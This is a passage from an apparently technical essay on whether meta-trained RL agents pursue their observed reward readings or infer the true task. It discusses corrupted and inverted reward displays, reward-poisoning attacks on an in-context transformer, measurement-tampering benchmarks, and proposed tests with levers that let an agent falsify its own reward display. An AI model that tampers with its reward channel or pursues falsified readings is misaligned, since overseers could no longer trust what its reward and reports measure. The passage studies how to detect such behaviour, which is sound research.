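Now suppose researchers freeze the weights and invert the display, so that it reads 0 for a payment and 1 for none. They use only episodes in which the cue marks the better arm. That arm pays nine times out of ten, so the display usually reads 0 when the agent pulls it. An agent that follows the best strategy from training now makes, on average, 7.35 of its ten pulls on the worse arm. It earns 3.12, while its readings total 6.88. An agent that always pulled the marked arm would earn 9, and its readings would total 1.

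Hubinger's criterion correctly implies that the first of these agents has learned to look up its goal. But the agent might have ended up on the worse arm either because it wanted high readings or because it wanted payments and believed the readings.

Running more episodes wouldn't help. With the display inverted and the cue right, the marked arm gives a reading of 1 with probability 0.1 and the other arm with probability 0.9, the same as in an ordinary training episode where the cue is wrong. The agent's choices depend only on its history, so whatever it values, it must behave as it does in the 5% of training episodes where the cue is wrong. The researchers could therefore have predicted the result from the training logs. More generally, if an altered display in task $m$ gives readings with the probabilities $P_{m'}(o \mid x, a)$ of another training task $m'$, and the two tasks are otherwise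 alike, the agent acts as it would in $m'$.

A more reliable cue delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. If the cue were right in 99.9% of training episodes, the odds that it was right would start at 999 to 1 and fall to 111, 12.3, 1.4 and 0.15 with each successive 0, so the agent would change arm after the fourth. Only a cue that had never been wrong would keep a fully rational agent on the marked arm indefinitely, but with such a cue, training would give the agent no reason to read the display.

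### What each hypothesis predicts

The same reasoning applies to other changes. In the table, the marked arm is the good one, and nobody has told the agent that the display has changed. The fixed-goal agent wants to pull the marked arm. The rule-following agent starts with that arm and switches after two 0s in a row. The re-targeted display case adds a button that never gave reward or a reading of 1 in training. The display now shows 1 whenever the agent presses the button and 0 when it pulls either arm.

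| Display at test | Signal-pursuing | Task-inferring | Fixed-goal | Rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | Moves to the arm that pays less | Moves to the arm that pays less | Keeps to the marked arm | Moves to the arm that pays less |
| Constant at 1 | Keeps to the marked arm | Keeps to the marked arm | Keeps to the marked arm | Keeps to the marked arm |
| Constant at 0 | Pulls the marked arm twice, then alternates | Pulls the marked arm twice, then alternates | Keeps to the marked arm | Changes arm after every second pull |
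| Noisy (a coin flip each time) | Pulls the marked arm about 8 times in 10 | Pulls the marked arm about 8 times in 10 | Keeps to the marked arm | Changes arm after any two 0s in a row |
| Removed | Keeps to the marked arm | Keeps to the marked arm | Keeps to the marked arm | Keeps to the marked arm |
| Re-targeted to the button | Presses the button if it finds it and expects more 1s | Presses the button if it finds it and takes this for a new task | Keeps to the marked arm | Presses the button only if its rule extends to buttons |

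The signal-pursuing and task-inferring agents behave alike in the first five rows. They can differ for the button, because a task-inferring agent might conclude that the display is broken and go back to the cue. This depends on how the network generalises, since no training task includes a button that gives reward. The two agents would also behave differently if they knew in advance that the display was inverted, but here they have no way to know.

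Researchers should check how likely an altered history was in training. Ten 1s in a row from the marked arm occur in about a third of training episodes, so a display stuck at 1 looks normal. With the best strategy, ten 0s in a row occur in only about three training episodes in a million, so a real network might not match the entries for a constant 0, which describe an ideal agent. The tests can still be useful for detecting simple rules. The belief-tracking agents and the rule-following agent both pull the marked arm six times but in a different order, which a researcher who recorded only totals would miss.

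Removing the display also takes some care. Researchers often blank out an input by setting it to 0, but 0 is a valid reading here, so the network can't distinguish a blank display from one that shows ten failures. To remove the reward properly, they would need a separate input for "no reading", and training would need to have included examples that used it.

An agent that ignores an altered display does not necessarily have a fixed goal either. It may make little use of reward at all. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that language models' improvement hardly changed when the rewards in their context were false or missing.

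The test would be more informative if the agent had another way to observe payments, such as seeing a coin drop into a tray after each one. The coins and the display would always agree in training, and only the display would be inverted at test. An agent that then follows the coins isn't pursuing the display, but one that follows the display might be pursuing it or might merely have learned to trust it more than the coins. Another approach is to train agents to expect wrong displays, which gives them a reason to doubt what they read.

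### Rewards that the agent never met in training

Researchers have rarely changed the observed reward alone. They more often give a meta-RL agent a task with a new reward function, which changes both the observed reward and the latent task reward. To the agent, this looks the same as re-targeting only the observed reward, because it never sees the latent one.

Jake Grigsby and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin ran several such tests in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. In one, the agent controlled a simulated two-legged walker with one of 10,000 generated bodies, which differed in the shape of the torso and feet, the range of the joints, the damping of the motors and the friction of the ground. The agent had to infer its body from experience over two episodes of 250 steps. The training reward was always the same and was highest when the walker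 was upright, with its torso above 1.2 metres, and moving forward at 1 metre per second or more.

During testing, the agents received new bodies and one of six rewards. Three were the walking reward and two similar rewards, for standing and running. The other three were for walking backwards, crouching, and walking in a crouch. Agents trained with standard meta-RL did well on the walking reward but failed to follow the last three, which were unfamiliar.

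One would expect this result from the bandit with a perfectly reliable cue. The reward function was the same for every body, so the readings could help the agent identify its body but not its goal. A task-inferring agent would have had no reason to consider crouching as a possible goal. A signal-pursuing agent would have learned that walking forward produces high readings, but would have had no experience looking for other ways to produce them. A fixed-goal agent would keep walking. The result shows that a reward input doesn't by itself make an agent follow new rewards, but it fits all of the hypotheses.

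Grigsby and colleagues varied the number of training rewards in a grid world called ColorGrid. Each cell of a 9 by 9 grid gives a different reward, and the agent should find the best cell and stay there. The agent sees its position only through a hidden relabelling of the cells, so moving to a neighbouring cell appears to take it somewhere unrelated. Each task combines one relabelling with one set of cell rewards, and the agent gets six attempts at it.

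With few training rewards, the agents did well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. More training rewards narrowed the gap, but the agents needed many even with a single fixed relabelling. To close the gap on new relabellings as well, training had to include a wide variety of both rewards and relabellings. This supports the argument that varied training leads agents to follow their observed reward, and suggests that the amount of variety matters a great deal. The experiment might exaggerate how much variety agents need, because its agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, which the researchers call slightly unfair to meta-RL. In a smaller grid, agents that collected their own experience did substantially better.

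An agent that adapts to new rewards in ColorGrid can't be relying on a fixed preference for certain cells, but it might be pursuing either the rewards themselves or the reward readings it observes.

### Missing skills and different goals

The walker's failure doesn't establish that its goal is to walk forward, because an agent that cares only about its observed reward could also fail if it lacked any of the necessary skills. To follow a reward for crouching, an agent has to notice that its usual behaviour no longer earns much, try other movements, connect higher rewards with lower postures, and control its body in a crouch. Hubinger's post lists among its open questions whether one can definitively tell if an agent's capabilities or its objective failed to generalise.

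The reward for walking backwards multiplies a term for standing height by a factor that depends on speed. The factor is 0 at 1 metre per second forwards, 0.5 at rest and 1 at 1 metre per second backwards. If it changes linearly in between, as the word "ramp" in the paper suggests, slowing from 1 to 0.5 metres per second forwards would raise it from 0 to 0.25. So the agent didn't need to master walking backwards to improve its observed reward. But training never required it to walk slowly, so it might still have lacked the skill of stopping without falling over, or the habit of trying different speeds.

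MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, allows a better test, because the researchers could choose a goal that was within the arm's abilities. Grigsby and colleagues trained their hybrid system, MetaBFM, on 45 of these tasks, such as opening doors and pressing buttons, with 100 variations of each. They then replaced the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden target. At each step the reward was

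$$10 \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{1.2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres, with a reward of 20 instead within 5 centimetres. The agent could therefore tell from each reading whether it was getting closer. The researchers placed the targets near positions that the gripper had already visited when they set the system to explore.

The system has a setting for following rewards as a standard meta-RL agent does, and in this setting its success stayed near chance. In another setting, it improved over many episodes, although training had covered only two at a time. This other setting uses a behaviour foundation model, a system that learns many behaviours without rewards and then works out which of them suits a given reward. The system describes each state by a list of learned features $\phi(s)$ and looks for weights $z$ that make

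$$r \approx \phi(s)^\top z$$

fit the rewards it has seen. It then acts as it has learned to act for those weights.

The same network succeeded in the second setting, so the arm could reach the targets and the rewards contained enough information to find them. Poor control of the arm therefore can't explain the failure in the reward-following setting. The network might have been unable to work out the right movements from the reward readings, because in training it could use the reward mainly to fill in the details of a familiar kind of task. It might also have pursued those familiar tasks for their own sake. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run in MetaWorld.

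In the successful setting, the designers wrote the calculation that connects rewards to behaviour. If someone altered the readings, the calculation would produce different weights, and the system would pursue whatever states were associated with high readings. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what a network comes to pursue when it has to learn that connection itself.

The same agents also tend to fail when the kind of goal stays the same, which is a further reason to suspect missing skills. *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used computer-generated game levels to train agents of the type that Duan and colleagues introduced. The agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In one game, agents trained only on easy levels could also handle a mixture of easy and hard ones, but in another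 they couldn't. This type of agent plays simple bandits near-optimally, but according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, it hardly improved on locomotion tasks in several studies after a small initial gain. So Bayes' rule predicts a trained network's behavior reasonably well in bandits but poorly in locomotion tasks.

Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by choosing new rewards that the agent can earn with behaviour it already shows. For example, they could first train walkers to walk, crouch or stand, with a light that signals which of these earns reward. At test, the light would signal walking, but the reward readings would be higher for crouching. The agents would know how to crouch, so a lack of motor skill could not explain why they kept walking, if they did. The researchers would still need to check that the agents had practised changing their behaviour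 in response to low readings. If the light had always matched the rewarded behaviour in training, an agent might ignore the readings for the same reason as in the bandit.

### Altering a signal derived from reward

An experiment from 2018 comes closer to Hubinger's protocol, although it was published first and had a different purpose. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick wanted to explain how the brain's dopamine system works together with the prefrontal cortex. In the standard theory, dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected:

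$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of the situation. The error then strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. Wang and colleagues suggested that it might also tell the prefrontal cortex about recent rewards, so that dopamine could change behaviour without changing any connections.

One simulation modeled an experiment in which rats chose between a lever with a small, certain reward and one with a large, risky reward. The rats chose a lever less often when the experimenters blocked dopamine activity during its rewards, and more often when they stimulated dopamine after it failed to deliver food.

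In the simulation, the safe arm always gave a reward of 1. The risky arm gave 4 with probability 0.125 in some episodes and 0.5 in others, so its average reward per pull was 0.5 or 2. Each episode began with ten forced pulls, five of each arm, followed by 20 in which the agent chose the arm. The agent consisted of two recurrent networks, a critic that estimated values and an actor that made the choices. The critic received the true reward as an input, while the actor received the prediction error instead.

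After training with correct errors, the researchers froze the weights and altered only the actor's input. In one condition, they subtracted 4 from the error whenever the risky arm gave a reward. In another, they subtracted 1 whenever the actor chose the safe arm. In a third, they added 1 whenever the risky arm gave no reward. The actor's preferences shifted as the rats' had. Because the weights were fixed, the shift must have come from the network's memory of the altered errors.

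So altering a signal derived from reward can redirect a meta-trained network without further training. But this is only an approximate test of what happens when the observed reward itself is wrong, because the altered input was the prediction error and the critic still received accurate rewards.

The shift also fits both signal-pursuit and task-inference, for the same reason as in the bandit with a cue. Subtracting 4 from the error makes a payment from the risky arm look much like a failure. A failure is 1.75 times as likely in episodes where the risky arm is poor ($0.875 / 0.5$), so five apparent failures multiply the odds of such an episode by about 16. This figure ignores changes in the critic's estimates, but an actor that pursued real payments and relied on its input would still have good reason to prefer the safe arm. The other alterations could also resemble normal episodes. When the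 risky arm is good, the critic's estimate is higher, so a safe payment of 1 produces a lower error. Subtracting 1 after safe choices may therefore have given the actor apparent evidence that the risky arm was good.

An experiment on mice complicates the comparison. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024), mice learned to choose between two ports, each of which usually led to a different place where water might be available. When one place was likely to have water, the other was unlikely to, and the two sometimes swapped. The mice used water as evidence about which place was currently better, and after they found it in one place, their dopamine response to the other fell. Yet activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome didn't change the next choice, although activating them just after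 a choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. The paper reproduces the main results with a model similar to the meta-RL account, except that its recurrent network learned by predicting observations and received no prediction error as an input. The mice presumably wanted the water as well as learning from it, so the study doesn't separate reward as evidence from reward as a goal. It does identify a problem with altering an artificial agent's reward signal. The mice could still see, hear and taste whether they had received water, and an agent with a similar second source of information may ignore the altered signal whatever it values.

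## Training with an observed reward that is sometimes wrong

If the display was accurate throughout training, an agent has no reason to doubt it later, so altering it only at test can't separate agents that pursue the readings from agents that believe them. Researchers instead corrupt the display in some training episodes while the optimiser still receives the true payment. An agent that pursues the readings can then earn a different training return from one that infers the task. This extends Case C of the lever example from one useless action to many kinds of error. After training, researchers freeze the network and test it on corruptions it has not seen.

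Some existing designs, such as those in *MELD* (2020) and *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), train on a detailed reward but give the agent only a sparse one at test. The sparse reward is less informative but never false, so these designs don't expose the agent to an observed reward that is sometimes wrong.

### Errors that separate the agents

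Random errors in the observed reward are not enough to distinguish a signal-pursuing agent from a task-inferring agent. In the ten-pull bandit, the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad arm with probability 0.1. Suppose the display flips each reading with probability 0.2. The display then shows 1 with probability 0.74 for the good arm and 0.26 for the bad arm. The good arm still has the higher average reading, so both agents choose it.

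The error has to change which arm has the highest average reading. Suppose the display in some training episodes shows 3 on 40% of the pulls of the bad arm, and is otherwise accurate. That arm's average reading is then $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 1.26$, compared with 0.9 for the good arm. Over ten pulls of the bad arm, an agent sees an average total of 12.6 but earns 1, while ten pulls of the good arm show and earn it 9. Training on the clean payment therefore penalises pursuing high readings by up to 8 in an episode with this fault. If only one episode in a hundred has the fault, the penalty averages at most 0.08 per episode, and training might respond to it slowly.

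A missing reading can have the same effect as a false one. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes the monitored Markov decision process, in which a monitor between the environment's reward and the agent may show an "unobservable" symbol instead of a number. In one example, the agent can press a button to see its rewards, but it is penalized while monitoring is on. The best policy is to walk to the rewarded cell with monitoring off, because the reward counts even if the agent never sees it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any reward, but its task is the same.

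Suppose one arm of the bandit has no display, the agent can see which one, and this arm is equally likely to be the good or the bad one. A signal-pursuing agent that counts a blank as 0 always pulls the other arm, and both sees and earns 5 on average. A task-inferring agent can pull the arm with the display once and switch to the arm without one if the display shows 0. It sees only 4.19 on average but earns 7.88, so training on the payment favours the task-inferring agent.

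### A transformer trained on altered rewards

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) ran an experiment close to this design in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They started from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network that learns to predict the best action for the current task from a history of actions and rewards. In their main test, each task is a bandit with five arms and 500 steps. Each arm's average reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3.

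An attacker alters what the network sees. At each step, with probability 0.4, the network observes

$$o_t = r_t + \varphi(a_t)$$

instead of the true reward $r_t$, where $\varphi$ assigns a fixed amount to each arm. The attacker learns these amounts by REINFORCE, with the aim of making the network's true reward low, and pays a penalty if they are too large overall. The researchers trained attackers for 200 tasks at once. Over 20 rounds, the network practised naming the best arm from the altered histories, while an oracle that knew each task supplied the correct answers. For the tests, they used attackers from separate training runs.

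They measured performance by regret, the true reward that an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t} \big(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\big)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the chosen arm. An agent choosing at random would have an expected regret of about 167, since the best of five such arms averages $5/6$ and a random one averages $1/2$.

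The standard network had a regret of 59.4 against the attack built for it, while the adversarially trained network had 24.8. Thompson sampling, which assumes the rewards it observes are correct, had 97.7, and an algorithm designed to withstand contaminated rewards had 85.0. With clean rewards, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the standard one.

| Setting | Standard, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked | Standard, clean | Adversarially trained, clean |
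|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit (regret, lower is better) | 59.4 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| Linear bandit (regret, lower is better) | 71.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Grid world (reward, higher is better) | 143.5 | 267.5 | 306.8 | 267.4 |
| 3D room (reward, higher is better) | 70.2 | 116.8 | 110.0 | 112.7 |

The linear bandit has ten arms, but their average rewards all depend on the same two hidden numbers, combined with features of the arms that stay the same across tasks. Readings from a few arms therefore predict the rewards of the others, and a false reading tends to be inconsistent with the rest. This may be why the protection was almost complete in the linear bandit. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that what the network has learned about its task distribution makes implausible corruptions ineffective.

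In the grid world, one goal gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 2, and the attacker can add or subtract 1. Protection reduced the reward in clean episodes by more here, about 13%. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe one moment in training when the attacker raised the reading at the better goal from 2 to 3, a value the network had never seen. The network moved to a low-reward cell and stayed there, but after the next round of training it ignored the change. A signal-pursuing agent and a task-inferring agent should both have stayed at the better goal, so this mistake looks more like confusion over an unfamiliar input than evidence for either kind of agent.

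The protection was limited. The bandit attacks described so far add the same amount to an arm's reward throughout an episode. Adaptive attackers, which are also transformers, choose each alteration based on the history. Against the adaptive attacker built for it, the network trained on fixed attacks had a regret of 88.1, not much better than the standard network's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers lowered this to 37.1 but raised regret with clean rewards to 21.3. Adversarial training also gave no protection against random fixed amounts. The adversarially trained network had a regret of 38.7, compared with 37.2 for the standard one.

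### What follows from these results

The adversarially trained bandit network is not pursuing the raw readings. The attackers made worse arms look better, so a network that simply chose arms with high average readings would have done about as badly as Thompson sampling. The standard network's high regret doesn't show that it pursues the raw readings, because its training gave it no evidence that a reading could be false.

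The results are weaker evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning. The oracle gave this network the right answer for every history, whatever the network would have chosen, while an RL agent would have to try an arm with inflated readings, receive a low training reward, and gradually learn from the difference. The network also depended on good answers. When the researchers replaced 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best arm, regret under the same attack rose from 24.8 to 41.9.

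Training on correct actions also makes it less clear that the network has a goal. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it approximates posterior sampling, in which an agent chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, after allowing for the corruption. This behavior looks like task inference, but a network that has only learned which answer goes with which history could behave the same way. A more direct experiment would keep the attackers but train the network by RL on the clean reward instead of on the oracle's answers.

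The network also could not cause or prevent the corruption. It learned to choose well despite false reward readings, which is a different skill from not producing them when it can.

### Why the agent needs an assumption about the errors

No training method could protect an agent against every possible corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this in a model where each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

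$$o = C_s(R(s))$$

for some unknown corruption function $C_s$. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the highest worst-case regret that any policy can have.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $R^-(s) = 1 - R(s)$ and the corruption is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward is the same in both:

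$$C^-_s(R^-(s)) = C_s(1 - R^-(s)) = C_s(R(s))$$

The agent therefore has the same experiences and makes the same choices in both environments. But its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. In the ten-pull bandit, the mirror image of an accurate display is an inverted display with the arms swapped. The best strategy for an accurate display earns 8.38 on average, so in the mirror image it earns $10 - 8.38 = 1.62$. The mean of the two is 5, the same as an agent would earn by guessing.

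A task-inferring agent that can't check its evidence may behave badly even when very few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues compared an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that treats readings as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. In a set of environments they constructed, at most two states are corrupt and high rewards are common, yet both agents can end up in a state with the lowest possible true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, they lose 0.9 per step in the long run. The agent that treats readings as evidence can't find out which states are corrupt, so it typically settles on the reading it considers the best sign of high true reward, and a corrupt state may show exactly that reading.

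Other sources of information about the reward can solve this problem. In ordinary RL, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it gets no evidence that an observed reward is too high. Everitt and colleagues considered agents that can also learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, if standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good standing in the shower really is.

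Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent observes from each of them that the first state has reward 0 and the second has reward 1. The agent can be certain that these rewards are correct, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt. If it could observe each state's reward only from that state, it could rule out just one of the four possible pairs of rewards. In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, it can also learn the true reward by majority vote when it can observe that reward from more than $2q$ states.

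When an agent can't check its readings this way, it can limit the damage by not choosing the highest one. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid where one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while several uncorrupted tiles were worth 0.9. A standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. An agent that settled on a random tile from those with high readings had about the same observed reward, but its true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77.

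In meta-RL, the assumption about which errors to expect comes from the training distribution. The network of Sasnauskas and colleagues could learn that most readings are accurate and that an arm's false readings are all off by the same amount. Suppose an attacker alters 40% of each arm's readings, subtracting 2 for an arm worth 0.8 and adding 1 for an arm worth 0.5. The readings then average 0.0 and 0.9, so the worse arm looks better. But 60% of the first arm's readings still cluster around 0.8, and 60% of the second's around 0.5, so an agent that trusts each arm's larger cluster finds the better arm. An attacker that varies its alterations can break up these clusters, which may partly explain why the adaptive attacks were more successful.

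A network can have the information it needs and still use it badly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a game with two options. In some cases the reported payments reverse partway through, either because the options have swapped or because the reporter has begun to lie. The models can't tell which from the reports alone, but they can from a verified record of one round that shows both the actual and the reported payment. Given this record, a 72-billion-parameter model recognised every lying reporter, but it also called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. It made no such mistakes when the prompt stated the answer outright. The models had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning, and they came from older model families, so current models might do better.

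### A filter for known errors

Suppose an RL agent trained with a corrupted display and a clean training reward reliably finds the best arm. It might be task-inferring. Alternatively, it might have learned to clean up its readings and then pursue the result. Let $f$ be a filter that turns the history, including the latest reading, into a corrected reading. The agent would then choose its actions so as to make

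$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} f(\mathcal{H}_{k+1}) \,\Big|\, \mathcal{H}_t\Big]$$

high. If the filter recovers the true payment for every error that occurred in training, this sum equals the sum of latent task rewards there, and training can't favour either as the goal. In the bandit whose display sometimes shows 3, the filter could be as simple as "count a 3 as 0". A display that falsely showed 1 instead of 3 would get past it.

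The results of Sasnauskas and colleagues' experiment fit a filter of this kind. A network trained on small-budget attacks also did well against larger ones, with a regret of 35.7 against an attack with five times the budget, compared with 56.1 for the standard network. But it gained nothing against random alterations, even though these also add a fixed amount to each arm. It may therefore have learned how attackers try to hide the best arm rather than a general way to spot false readings. A task-inferring agent that expected only this sort of attack would show the same pattern, so testing on new attacks can distinguish it from a filter only if the agent also has evidence that the new readings are false.

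A design based on Nik Khah's game could supply it. In training, the display would have several kinds of fault, and an audit would occasionally show the actual reward for a pull. At test, the display would have a fault that never occurred in training, such as inversion. The agent first pulls one pair of arms, and audits of two pulls show that the display read 1 when the actual reward was 0, and 0 when it was 1. The agent then gets ten pulls on a new pair of arms, with the same display and no further audits. The new pair is essential because, with the old arms, the agent could rely on the audited rewards without working out what is wrong with the display. In Nik Khah's game, a second question about a new pair of options served the same purpose.

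| Display | Audits | Task-inferring agent earns | Agent with a fixed filter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Agree with the readings | 8.38 | 8.38 |
| Inverted | Contradict the readings | 8.38 | 1.62 |
| Inverted | None | 1.62 | 1.62 |

These figures assume that both agents trust the display unless something contradicts it, and that the task-inferring agent concludes from the audits that the display is inverted and will stay inverted. The filter removes only the faults it was trained on, so it leaves the inverted readings unchanged. The condition with an accurate display helps rule out the simpler explanation that the agent does the opposite of what the display suggests whenever it has seen an audit.

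Success would be good evidence against a fixed filter, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a task-inferring agent might also fail if it had never learned that a display could be inverted. Researchers could train a second network with inversion among its training faults to check whether this kind of network can learn to use the audits at all. If the second network passed and the first failed, the first would have learned something too narrow, but this could be either a filter or a set of beliefs about possible faults.

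Researchers could also look for the distinction inside the network. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied a similar ambiguity in language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. One of their datasets contains short programs that may remove a diamond from a vault, and three measurements meant to detect whether it is still there. The measurements are always correct in the trusted examples, but the untrusted examples include "fake positives", where all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. A model trained to detect the diamond may instead learn to predict the measurements, so they scored each technique by how often it ranked a real positive above a fake one. Their techniques outperformed simple baselines on most datasets but could still be improved.

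The same score could help researchers find the quantity inside a bandit network that predicts payments, before they alter that quantity to see how it affects the network's choices. They could collect the steps on which a faulty display shows 1 and test whether a candidate quantity distinguishes steps with a real payment from steps without one, including under a fault that was absent from training.

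The more kinds of error a filter can handle, the less it differs from task-inference. If it used audits, other arms and the rest of the history to work out the true payment under any fault, its output would be an estimate of the latent task reward. An agent that pursued this estimate would be task-inferring by definition. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. For almost all decision problems of a certain type, an agent that keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data arise. For an agent with a display, that model would include how payments and faults together produce the readings. The theorem covers only single decisions that don't affect the environment, made by agents that adapt to each change as if they knew what had changed. It doesn't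 cover a bandit agent, which has to discover the fault while pulling the arms.

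## Offering the agent control over its reward signal

In the experiments with faulty displays, the agent did not cause the faults and could not prevent them. Researchers could test whether an agent would falsify its own display by adding a lever that raises the reading and counting how often the agent pulls it. The count would be hard to interpret, because a new lever followed by high readings looks like one more rewarded object to an agent trained on many tasks.

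Suppose an agent is trained on ten-pull bandits that sometimes include a lever. In 10% of the training tasks the lever gives a real reward of 1 at every pull, in 1% it gives no real reward but makes the display read 1, and in the rest it does nothing. At test, the agent tries the lever once and the display reads 1. The odds are now 10 to 1 that the lever gives real reward, so a task-inferring agent expects a real reward of 0.91 from each further pull. The good arm gives only 0.9 on average, and the agent has not yet identified which arm that is. It therefore pulls the lever until the episode ends. If the lever only changes the display, the agent sees a total of 10 but gets no real reward, just as a signal-pursuing agent would.

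A test in which the agent leaves its reward channel alone can also mislead, because the agent may not have noticed the channel. In the simulator *REALab*, for example, movable blocks store the agent's feedback, but agents can solve the tasks without knowing that the blocks exist or that they can move.

### A choice between readings and payments

A better test would use an agent that has seen incorrect displays during training. It would also give the agent evidence that the lever breaks the link between display and payment, and require the agent to give up some payment to use the lever.

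Training must not predetermine whether the agent pursues high readings or true payment. If errors in the training readings penalise the pursuit of high readings, training may remove the tendency that researchers want to test for. Occasional random flips in the readings avoid this, because the action that pays more still has the higher average reading, so training on the true payment favours neither goal. The agent can still learn that readings are sometimes wrong, especially if an audit occasionally shows it the true payment. Training should also include levers that use up one pull and then make an arm pay more often, so that the agent learns to accept a loss now for a later gain.

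To test the agent, the researchers freeze its weights and begin the episode with forced pulls that show it what an arm and a lever do. The arm gives a reward of 1 half the time. When the lever is pulled, the display reads 0 and then locks at 1. Audits show that the arm still gives a reward only half the time while the display is locked. The researchers then reset the display and let the agent choose freely for ten pulls.

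If the agent pulls only the arm, its readings and its payments both total 5 on average. If it starts with the lever, its readings total 9, but it earns only 4.5. Three other versions of the lever serve as controls, each introduced with its own forced pulls and audits. The fixed-goal agent in the table has the goal of pulling the arm, and the rule-following agent repeats whatever action came before a reading of 1. The totals are for an agent that uses the lever first and then pulls the arm nine times, without random errors.

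| Effect of the lever on the other nine pulls | Readings | Payments | Signal-pursuing | Task-inferring | Fixed-goal | Rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the display at 1 | 9 | 4.5 | Uses it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| None | 4.5 | 4.5 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Makes the arm pay every time | 9 | 9 | Uses it | Uses it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
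| Makes the arm pay every time and locks the display at 0 | 0 | 9 | Leaves it | Uses it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The lever with no effect measures how often the agent pulls levers out of habit or to explore. The lever that makes the arm pay shows whether the agent can use a lever at all. If the agent never uses it, leaving the other levers alone is not evidence of restraint. The last lever offers payments without readings. Together, the first and last levers offer nearly the same choice that defines a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

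A task-inferring agent could still behave like a signal-pursuing one if it trusted the display more than the audits. Researchers can test for this with an ordinary bandit in which the display sometimes reads 0 when the audit shows a payment. Because these errors are random, both kinds of agent should count such pulls as successes when choosing an arm. An agent that does so has learned to believe the audits.

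An agent that had learned a rule such as "use any lever that 1s followed" would also appear to pursue the signal, at least for the first three levers. Varying the number of pulls needed to lock the display helps to tell the two apart. Suppose the lever takes $k$ pulls to lock the display, and the display reads 0 during all of them. With 10 free pulls, using the lever gives a total reading of $10-k$ instead of 5, so a signal-pursuing agent should use a lever that takes four pulls and leave one that takes six. With 20 free pulls, it should use a lever that takes nine and leave one that takes eleven. An agent following the simple rule would have no reason to change its behavior at these points. A task-inferring agent should leave the lever alone however many pulls it takes, since each pull on it loses half a payment on average.

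### Readings that lead to nothing else

An agent that pays for high readings may value them instrumentally, for what they lead to, rather than terminally, for their own sake. To separate the two, researchers could run the same test in two versions. In one, the readings don't affect anything that follows. In the other, a total reading of at least 7 unlocks a second round of ten pulls on the same arm, worth another 5 payments on average.

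In the second version, a task-inferring agent has a good reason to tamper. If it starts with the lever, it always unlocks the second round and earns $4.5 + 5 = 9.5$ on average. If it never uses the lever, it reaches a total of 7 with probability 0.17 and earns about 5.9. It should therefore falsify the display when readings unlock a second round and leave it alone when they don't. A signal-pursuing agent should falsify it in both versions, so tampering is evidence of terminal value only in the version where readings have no consequences.

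The agent has to know which version it is in, for example from a light whose meaning it learned in training. Training must also not teach it that high readings generally bring some other benefit, such as longer episodes. Otherwise, the agent might raise its readings to get that benefit even when the researchers had removed it.

None of the experiments below offers this choice to a meta-trained agent with frozen weights. In most of them, the agent's goal was part of its design, or the optimiser used the same number that the agent could alter.

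### From planners to trained networks

Majha and colleagues took the reward-replacing tile in their 2019 experiments from an earlier demonstration in the simulator *AIXIjs* (2017) and added three other tiles. One changed the reward function so that every square gave the maximum reward, one replaced the agent's observations with images of gold, and one changed the function that produced those observations. The last two raise the reward only if the program computes it from what the agent observes. Majha and colleagues used causal diagrams to predict that an agent would otherwise have no incentive to alter its observations.

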